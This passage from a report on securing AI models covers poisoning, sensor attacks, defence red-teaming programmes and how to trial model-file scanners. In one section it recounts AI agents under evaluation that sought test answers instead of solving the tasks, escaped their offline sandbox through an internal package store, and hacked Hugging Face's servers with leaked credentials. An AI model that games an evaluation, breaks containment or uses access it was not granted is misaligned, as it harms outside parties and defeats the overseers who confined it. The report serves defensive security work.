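Responsibility for poisoning is even harder to assign. The hospital has no access to the training data, the model supplier may have bought that data from someone else, and neither can inspect a public model's original dataset. A product the hospital buys can protect only the parts the hospital controls.

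### Sensors and the scene in front of them

Runtime monitors for language models inspect text, but the supply vehicle receives camera and heat images, laser distance measurements and radar signals, so a product that filters prompts is irrelevant to its driving. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that thinking about AI security has been "overly focused on the model". He says attackers can also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them.

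His slides set out eight such points for a military system. A file scanner addresses only one of them, direct manipulation of the model, and only partly. It does not stop someone from dazzling a camera, corrupting the feed between a sensor and the computer, or querying the model repeatedly to learn how it works.

Having several sensors gives the defender an advantage, though. A painted pattern might cause a rock to register as open ground on the camera, but the laser would still measure an obstacle. DARPA told applicants that their attacks would have to consider multiple sensors. A monitor can raise an alarm when the sensors disagree, but it must allow for dust, rain and glare, which also cause disagreements. Jamming makes this harder because the monitor may be unable to distinguish a jammed sensor from a broken one.

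Field conditions also hinder the attacker. According to DARPA, most research assumes an attacker with full access to the model's weights and exact control over its inputs. On a battlefield, an altered object has to work from different angles and distances, in changing light and weather. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) warns that laboratory findings don't necessarily show how well an attack works in a real operation. Buyers should be equally cautious about vendors' laboratory results for defences.

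### An opponent who has the product

Anyone can download a free scanner, and a determined state can probably obtain a commercial one. The state may also capture a vehicle that carries the model, the monitor and the alarm thresholds. Its engineers can then test attacks in private for months without alerting the defender. Researchers have bypassed both picklescan and ModelScan.

The best defences for this situation don't depend on keeping their design secret. An opponent who knows how a digital signature works still cannot forge one without the signing key, so the key should never be in the vehicle. A fixed speed limit near people also holds whatever the model outputs, as long as separate software enforces it. Content filters and anomaly detectors depend much more on the opponent not knowing their thresholds.

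SABER should eventually provide some evidence of how much an attacker gains from obtaining a copy of a system, which ordinary product tests do not measure. DARPA plans to give attackers different levels of knowledge, from full access to almost none, and compare the results.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face supplies nearly everyone who uses public models. The malicious dataset that ran code on its machines in July 2026 was part of a much larger attack by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents searched for the solutions instead of solving the exercises, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

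The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal store, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the internet, found leaked passwords and access keys, and used malicious datasets to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took administrator-level control of one group of computers and downloaded four private code repositories.

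No published evidence shows that the agents altered any model files, which would matter to everyone who downloaded one that month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, reports no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that the platform hosts). It also reports that the company checked its published software packages and found them clean. A later summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), identifies five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed. These datasets seem to have held ExploitGym material and solutions.

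This is encouraging but not conclusive. The agents could have changed some files, because they had found 14 users' credentials and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. They also published new datasets. Hugging Face based its findings on the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions against reading "no unauthorised package shipped" as "no write access existed".

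There is also no independent audit of the stored models. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but only for the week of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An organisation that recorded a model's checksum before July can check whether the file has changed since then by comparing that record with the copy on Hugging Face today.

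Model hubs are therefore targets themselves. These agents were looking for the answers to a test, but an attacker with similar access could have planted backdoors that reached thousands of organisations at once. A signature protects against this only if the publisher keeps the signing key off the hub.

The incident also shows how an isolated network can fail. Many organisations that call their networks disconnected still bring in software through an internal store like OpenAI's, and that store is also a way out. An air-gapped network, which is physically separate from outside networks, would have removed this route. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff then decided that the evaluation could continue.

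### The case for an air-gapped product

HiddenLayer sells a version of its platform for such networks. HiddenLayer (2026) describes this version as the first to protect AI models in fully classified, disconnected environments. It runs on the customer's own computers and includes file scanning, automated attack tests and runtime defence. Data stays with the customer unless they choose to share it.

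The argument for buying a product that never contacts its vendor is strong. An organisation with classified models cannot upload them to a cloud scanner, so its realistic alternative may be a collection of free tools or no check at all. Even sending a file's checksum to an outside service could reveal which model a military unit uses. An offline product also gives an attacker fewer connections to exploit.

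Hugging Face's experience gives another reason to use local tools. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, the services blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open model on their own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside service. Hugging Face recommends preparing such a model before an incident, and an air-gapped organisation would have to use one because it cannot connect to online services.

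HiddenLayer could also fairly object to any demand for public results, because its defence customers may have tested the product thoroughly and classified the findings. A lack of published evidence doesn't mean the product failed, and government customers that keep buying it presumably see some value in it.

Running a scanner offline solves problems of access and secrecy but does not improve detection. A scanner that misses an attack in the cloud will also miss it on a classified network, and may miss it for longer because updates are carried in by hand. Somebody must also verify each update, since it is a file from outside the network. Buyers should ask how often updates come, who signs them, which features need a connection and what the product does when its licence or rules expire.

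In its announcement, HiddenLayer describes the platform as "designed to support" strict federal security and classification requirements. That phrase describes what the platform is meant to do, so a buyer still needs to see the formal approval for its own network.

### What a place on SHIELD means

In January 2026 HiddenLayer announced that it had been selected for SHIELD, a US Missile Defense Agency contract with a $151 billion ceiling. The agency is using SHIELD to buy technology for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system.

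SHIELD is a multiple-award, indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract. The agency first chooses a group of companies that may receive work, then issues task orders for particular jobs to companies in that group. The $151 billion ceiling applies to the whole contract, so it isn't a measure of HiddenLayer's share. The company's announcement doesn't list a task order or an amount.

HiddenLayer attributes its selection to successful past performance on federal contracts. That record is meaningful evidence that the company delivers what it agrees to and can satisfy government buyers. But it doesn't measure how well the scanner works, because it includes no counts of what the scanner caught, missed and left undecided.

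The award makes later evidence more likely. If the agency orders HiddenLayer's product for a missile defence system, it will probably test the product in that system. Other government buyers could then ask to see the results.

### What defence programmes have tested and published

DARPA announced its first large programme in this area, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. GARD funded research into defences against deceptive inputs and poisoned training data. Its teams released a test platform called Armory and contributed to an open library of attacks and defences, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. They tested research methods, mostly on recorded or simulated data. GARD's tools are useful to vendors for testing, but a vendor that uses them cannot claim GARD's results for its own product.

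SABER plans two nine-month outdoor exercises, the first with driverless ground vehicles and the second with drones, according to its call for proposals. Teams of attackers may alter the surroundings, jam or mislead sensors, and break into the systems that collect data and retrain the model. They start without passwords or copies of the model's weights. They try to slow the vehicles down in the first exercise and to make the drones' missions fail in the second.

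Bastian gives the formula for the attackers' score:

R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled so that they can be added, and a, b and c are weights that sum to 1. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2. The programme requires R to rise by 20% over the first experiment, which would be to 2.4 in this example, and its stretch target is a 40% rise.

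A rising score means that the attackers are getting better, but it does not measure how well any defence works. DARPA states explicitly that it is not interested in defence under SABER. The programme excludes generative models, so it will not test monitors for language models. It also excludes attacks that only steal passwords or damage the computer, which rules out most model malware. Its tests of poisoned data pipelines will probably be the most relevant part for buyers.

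There are no public results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. Although the headline refers to defense, the work consists of finding weaknesses. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for attacks that work in the physical world. Both announcements describe planned work. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve any publication, so detailed findings may never become public.

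Defence testing guidance is further along for ordinary computer security than for AI. The Department of Defense's guidebook on cybersecurity testing describes six phases, from understanding the requirements to a full assessment by testers acting as the enemy. In March 2025 Bastian judged that the equivalent for AI had hardly gone beyond isolated tests for weaknesses. According to Bastian, no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI attack teams, adequate tools for them or a place to test. The department had issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems in December 2024, but it is guidance for planning tests and cannot be used as evidence that a product works.

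According to ExecutiveGov, civilian guidance issued in 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advised organisations to verify where data comes from and to control its quality. Both measures are sound, but neither would reveal that an enemy had staged a scene for the cameras.

Government audits have so far looked mainly at management. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2023 that the Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. The report did not evaluate any security product, but its finding suggests that different parts of the department may have bought AI to different standards.

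The Robotics Research Center at West Point, the US Army's academy, is building an AI Security Assessment Tool with Concurrent Technologies Corporation, a contractor. ExecutiveBiz reports that the tool will run model-theft attacks to find out which model designs and training methods leak the most and how well certain safeguards protect against theft. The announced plan does not cover malware or backdoors, and the announcement includes no test results.

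### How ready each function is

Governments often describe the maturity of a technology with technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed and the US defence department also uses:

| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles |
| 2 | An idea for using them |
| 3 | Early experiments that support the idea |
| 4 | Working parts in a laboratory |
| 5 | Working parts in conditions that resemble real use |
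| 6 | A prototype in conditions that resemble real use |
| 7 | A prototype in real use |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests |
| 9 | A finished system that has succeeded in real missions |

A readiness level applies to one use in one setting. A file scanner that companies run every day may be at level 9 for them but much lower for a vehicle that uses a custom file format. The scale measures maturity rather than accuracy, so a mature scanner can still have poor recall.

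The ranges below are judgements made for this report from public evidence. No government body or vendor has confirmed them. Classified tests could justify higher levels for some products.

| Function | Ordinary connected office | Contested setting | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums and signatures | 8–9 | 6–8 | Well understood and usable offline, but field retraining requires new approvals and safe keys |
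| Restricted loading | 8–9 | 6–8 | Needs no network, but covers few formats and has had flaws |
| Static file scanning | 8–9 | 5–7 | In daily use and available offline, but no public results on custom formats, and adaptive attackers have evaded it |
| Dynamic file scanning | 5–7 | 4–5 | Many false alarms in research tools, and heavy demands on hardware |
| Screening of training data | 5–7 | 3–5 | Provenance checks are mature, but new terrain confuses outlier filters |
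| Search for learned backdoors | 4–5 | 3–4 | Good results on a few kinds of backdoor, mostly in models that researchers built |
| Monitoring of language models | 8–9 | 4–6 | Widely sold, but independent tests used fixed prompts and no adaptive opponent |
| Monitoring of sensor-based models | 4–6 | 3–5 | Comparing sensors is promising, but public field results under attack are lacking |
| Repair of a poisoned model | 3–4 | 2–3 | Works only in limited experiments and can damage the model |

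The ranges for contested settings are wide because so little has been published. HiddenLayer's scanner might deserve a 7 or more if a defence customer has used it successfully in the field, and the company's announcement suggests that some have. Outsiders can't confirm this without details of the formats, attacks and conditions.

A high level for one product does not make up for a low level for another. If the supply vehicle relies on a sensor monitor at level 4 to detect that an enemy has deceived its cameras, a file scanner at level 7 does not make the vehicle any readier for that attack. Its designers would have to protect it in some other way, such as by lowering its speed, using a human driver for the most exposed part of the route or adding a second sensor that works on a different principle.

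## Running a trial before relying on a product

Like a readiness level, a test result applies only to the setting it came from. A buyer with unusual models, formats or opponents must run a trial to find out how a product performs with them. No standard procedure for such a trial exists. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about draft guidance for language models, describes consistent practices for evaluating AI as only beginning to emerge. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which now uses the name Department of War (DoW), has more specific testing rules for its own systems, and a buyer can adapt many of them.

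A trial has seven steps:

1. Write down the threat and the outcome that the organisation cannot accept.
2. List the formats and data that it actually uses.
3. Build harmless and malicious test sets that the vendor has not seen.
4. Fix the product's settings and the pass marks.
5. Run the tests, including tests of what happens when something breaks.
6. Let an independent, authorised team try to get past the product and adapt as it learns.
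7. Repeat the tests after updates.

### The threat and the formats

Suppose an engineering company receives 200 models a month and wants a file scanner. It might describe the threat as a model file that runs an attacker's code when an engineer loads it, and the unacceptable outcome as theft of the key used to sign approved models. Naming the outcome lets the company judge its defences together. If the scanner misses a malicious file but the file runs in a sandbox with no access to the key, the defences have still prevented the theft.

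DoW's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) requires tests to cover an opponent's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. For this company, the most likely attack is probably known malware in a public download. The most dangerous is a file that an attacker with a copy of the scanner has built specifically to target the company. MITRE's catalogue can help the company choose which attacks to test, because it labels attack techniques as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized".

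The company should list its formats by counting the files it received over the past three months, including scripts, settings and archives. The list should also include the format its models are converted to for use in a vehicle. Each important format needs its own result. If three-quarters of the malicious test files are pickle and the rest are TensorFlow Lite, a scanner that catches every pickle file and none of the others will still score 75%.

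### Test files the vendor has not seen

A vendor can tune a product to files it already has. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) addresses a similar problem in AI systems by requiring an independent test set that testers never share with developers. It must contain no training examples and must include unfamiliar cases. The manual excludes generative AI and was not written for scanners, but the rule suits a product trial well. Defense One (2026) reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does something similar in a programme that gives image-analysis models "blind data".

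The harmless files should come from the company's own collection, including unusual ones its engineers built. Security staff or a hired laboratory can make the malicious files on an isolated network. These files should contact a dummy server in the laboratory and steal only dummy keys. Files whose code does nothing are a poor substitute, because a scanner that analyses what code does could correctly clear them.

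A buyer should label each test file according to how it was built, as in the eBay test, and never according to another scanner's result. In that test, Lan and colleagues also ran the scanners offline and turned off telemetry, the automatic reports that software sends to its maker. A cloud scanner receives a copy of every file it checks, so a buyer testing one should hold back some files for a second round.

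A trial of a backdoor detector needs both clean and backdoored models, trained the same way, and the vendor must not know the triggers. A trial of a runtime monitor needs ordinary traffic mixed with planted instructions and false facts. If an automated judge scores the results, people should check a sample of them, because such judges are unreliable.

### How many files are enough

If a scanner catches all 299 independent malicious files of a certain kind, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of such files. A scanner that misses 1% has a 99% chance of catching each file, so its chance of catching all 299 is 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%. A scanner with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to catch them all.

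The general formula, with m as the miss rate to rule out and n as the number of files, is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m), rounded up

| Miss rate to rule out | Files needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A tester who wants to allow one miss at the 1% level needs 473 files and must choose that number in advance. Adding files after a miss until the result looks acceptable gives the product extra chances to pass.

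A scanner with a true miss rate of only 0.5% would fail the 299-file test about 78% of the time. One miss is weak evidence that the scanner is bad, so the buyer should examine the missed file before rejecting the scanner.

The files also have to be independent, so 300 renamed copies of one attack count as a single sample. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious families in the eBay test. Even if those families were independent, this result would only support a miss rate below about 4.2%, and only for the kinds of attack the researchers built.

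Backdoored models are harder to produce in such numbers. Engineers could train 299 small road-sign models, but a buyer testing a detector for large language models may have to use only 29, which would support a much weaker conclusion.

A trial also needs a large enough sample of harmless files. If a scanner flags 15 of 300 harmless files, its measured false-positive rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

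### Why the number says little about an adaptive attacker

The calculation treats each future attack as a random draw from the same kind of files as those in the test. A perfect score on pickle files is therefore no evidence of how well the scanner detects attacks in TensorFlow Lite files, and little evidence of how well it detects those of an adaptive attacker, who chooses files the scanner misses.

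Suppose a scanner misses 0.5% of the possible variations of an attack. An attacker who privately tries 1,000 independent variations has more than a 99% chance of finding one that gets through, and can then reuse it every time. Although the scanner's recall on random samples is 99.5%, its recall against this attacker is zero until the vendor fixes the weakness.

A DoD (2025) guidebook on testing AI systems for defence recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Ordinary statistical test plans assume that a system's behaviour changes smoothly between the conditions tested, but a small change in input can sharply change an AI model's output. To measure worst-case performance, the guidebook suggests running a series of attacks and using each result to guide the next attempt.

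### Fixing settings and pass marks

Before the first test, the company should record the product's version, the date of its rules, every setting, the time limit for each scan and the computer it runs on. Lan and colleagues recorded nearly all of this but not the processor and memory, so a buyer cannot use their timings to predict how fast the product will run on another machine.

The company might set these pass marks:

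- The scanner flags all 299 malicious pickle files.
- It flags at most 5% of the harmless files.
- It leaves at most 10% of the harmless files undecided.
- It finishes 95% of scans within two minutes.

Setting the pass mark before the trial prevents anyone from choosing one to fit the results. A vendor's request to change a setting after a poor result may be reasonable, but a fair retest requires new files. DoW does not accept knowledge that a system will fail as a reason to change the test plan, and it requires testers to record every deviation and the reason for it. It also requires testers to be independent of the developers. In a commercial trial, this means that the vendor's staff cannot be testers, and preferably the manager who wants to buy the product is not one either.

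### Testing what happens when something breaks

Even a scanner with excellent recall gives no protection if it crashes and models go into service unchecked. DoW requires tests in "disrupted, disconnected, intermittent, and low bandwidth" conditions. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) uses a fictional emergency-vehicle dispatch system to show what to test first. Its priorities include how the system works when compromised, switches to a backup and recovers. It also recommends varying the network conditions and the load.

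The pass marks below are illustrations for the engineering company's scanner:

| Condition | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Cut the network for 72 hours | Same verdicts as before on 100 known files, and no unchecked model released |
| Outdated rules | Load rules that are 90 days old | Recall on malware published since then at most 5 points lower, and a visible warning about the rules' age |
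| Overload | Submit three times the busiest hour's files | 95% of verdicts within 15 minutes, and no unchecked model released |
| Unsupported files | Submit 50 damaged files or files in unlisted formats | All 50 held and marked "not scanned" |
| Failed scanner | Stop the scanner 20 times during a scan | No model released, and an alert within five minutes each time |
| Restoration | Replace an approved model with an altered one | Staff restore the approved version within an hour, and its checksum matches |

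An unreliable connection can cause problems that a complete disconnection does not. Testers should interrupt a rule update halfway and confirm that the scanner keeps its previous complete set of rules.

These pass marks suit a company that can wait for a result. A monitor on a moving supply vehicle would need to switch to simpler software within a time limit set in fractions of a second.

The restoration test checks the staff as much as the product. Staff need to know where the clean copy is, who may approve restoring it and how to confirm that it still works. DoW tells managers to budget for test systems that they can destroy or restore, and to use a separate test range when attacking the live system would be unsafe.

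### Letting a team adapt its attempts

The adaptive team should have the access that the most dangerous attacker would probably have. For a scanner on general sale, that includes a working copy and its documentation. The team needs written authorisation, an isolated place to work and a list of systems it must not touch. DoW requires the system's owner and the testers to agree on rules for the test, including lists of permitted and forbidden targets.

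The company should also give the team enough time, perhaps ten working days, and freedom to pursue whatever it finds. The team's report should describe how long the first successful attack took, what knowledge it required and whether another control stopped it. The percentage of attacks that succeeded would mean little, because the team deliberately repeats whatever works.

A good pass mark is that no successful evasion leads to the unacceptable outcome. If the team gets a file past the scanner in three days but cannot reach the signing key from the sandbox, the company's defences have passed even though the scanner failed. Requiring that nobody gets past the scanner is a worse pass mark, because researchers have evaded several scanners and the company could meet it by hiring a weak team.

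### Repeating the tests after updates

An update that repairs one weakness can introduce another. The 2025 edition of the defence department's cyber testing guidebook replaced its earlier six phases with what Standard describes as a repeated cycle of "test-fix-test". DoW's reasons for reassessing a system include new software releases, new components, new attack methods and changes at suppliers.

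Running the full trial after every rule update would be impractical. The company could automate a short test with 59 malicious and 100 harmless files for routine updates, and repeat the full trial once a year or after a major release. It should keep adding new files, because the vendor may have learned to recognise the old ones. If recall clearly drops in a short test, the company can return to the previous version while the vendor investigates.

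### A worked example with 200 models a month

The pass marks allow the scanner to flag 5% of harmless models and leave another 10% undecided. To see whether it can afford this, the company has to estimate the work involved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

- One model in 1,000 is malicious, which is nearly eight times the rate that MalHug found on Hugging Face in 2024 (91 in about 706,000).
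- The scanner flags 80% of malicious models, clears 5% and leaves 15% undecided. These rates are worse than a perfect score on 299 pickle files because they include other formats and unfamiliar attacks.
- An analyst needs 30 minutes to review an alert and 90 minutes to examine an undecided model, which comes with no finding to start from.
- Analysts recognise every malicious model they review.

The company receives 2,400 models a year, so it expects 2.4 malicious ones. It could release undecided models automatically (fail open) or hold them for review (fail closed):

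| | Release undecided models | Hold undecided models |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 10 | 10 |
| Undecided models to examine a month | 0 | 20 |
| Analyst hours a month | 5 | 35 |
| Malicious models missed a year | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Releasing undecided models lets a malicious one through about every two years. Holding them reduces this to about one every eight years but takes another 360 hours of work a year, or about 1,000 hours for each malicious model stopped. At MalHug's rate, stopping each one would take about 7,750 hours.

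Whether that much work is justified to prevent a rare event depends on how much damage the event would do. A company that stores signing keys near its models could reasonably decide to do the work. A research group that loads every model in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing might accept the extra risk.

The company can also reduce the time it spends on held models. Before an analyst starts work, the company can ask the engineer who requested the model whether a safetensors version exists or whether the project still needs the model. If the engineers' answers settle half the cases, the monthly total falls from 35 hours to 20.

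The results also depend on how often analysts are assumed to make mistakes. If they wrongly release one in ten of the malicious models they review, expected misses rise to 0.67 a year when undecided models go through and 0.35 when they are held. Holding undecided models then cuts misses by only half, rather than by three-quarters.

The false-positive rate has the largest effect on the workload. At the 92% rate that Lan and colleagues measured for ModelAudit on their synthetic files, the company would spend 92 hours a month reviewing about 185 alerts. The company's own models would probably cause fewer alerts, but only a trial on those models can show how many.

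### Making the decision

The person who would answer for the harm should make the decision. Under DoW's rules, the test team recommends accepting a product or returning it to the developer for repair, and the programme manager decides what to do. A buyer has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Accept | The product met every pass mark, and no attack led to the unacceptable outcome |
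| Accept with added controls | The product missed a pass mark, but another tested control covers the weakness |
| Limit to a lower-risk use | The product works for some formats or conditions but not for those in high-risk systems |
| Reject | A failure could cause the unacceptable outcome, and no affordable control would prevent it |

Suppose the company's scanner flagged all 299 malicious pickle files but left every TensorFlow Lite file undecided, and the adaptive team evaded it but did not reach the signing key. The company could accept the scanner for pickle files if engineers hold any model it leaves undecided and load every model for the first time in the sandbox. It could not rely on the scanner to protect a TensorFlow Lite road-sign model.

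A company can easily promise added controls and then forget them. DoD's (2025) guide to AI cybersecurity risk lets organisations adjust their security controls but not accept unmanageable risks. It also requires them to track any unresolved risk until they close it. The company should likewise give each added control an owner and a deadline, and have the acceptance expire after a year unless someone renews it.

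### Evidence to demand in the contract

The time to ask for evidence is before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale. DoW's rules for contracts cover test reports, access to the contractor's laboratories and responsibility for repairs if the government rejects a system. DoD's 2024 manual adds access to training data and models, which matters when the security product is itself an AI model. An ordinary customer has less bargaining power than a defence department but can reasonably ask for:

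- the numbers of malicious and harmless files that each major version flagged, cleared and left undecided, broken down by format
- permission to test the product, hire an adaptive team and share the results
- notice before the vendor changes supported formats, default settings or where it processes files
- test results showing that a fix works, not just a statement that the vendor has made it
- a deadline for fixing serious misses, and a refund or a way out of the contract if the vendor fails to meet it
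- signed updates, and a written account of what happens when the rules or licence expire

If a vendor refuses to allow testing, the buyer has good reason to consider other vendors. Withholding source code is much less worrying, because a buyer can measure a scanner's recall without it.

The vendor may offer a trial that another customer has already run. That can save a lot of work if the formats and threats match, but several signs suggest a weak trial:

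- The vendor chose the malicious files, or had seen them before.
- The test included few harmless files, or none from real projects.
- The report gives a single score and leaves out undecided files.
- Someone changed the settings after seeing the first results and then reused the same files.
- The attack team had only a day, or could not examine the product.
- Nobody disconnected, overloaded or stopped the product.

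A buyer should be suspicious of a report that lists no weaknesses, since even good scanners miss some attacks. The buyer should ask for the raw results and rerun a few of the tests on its own models.
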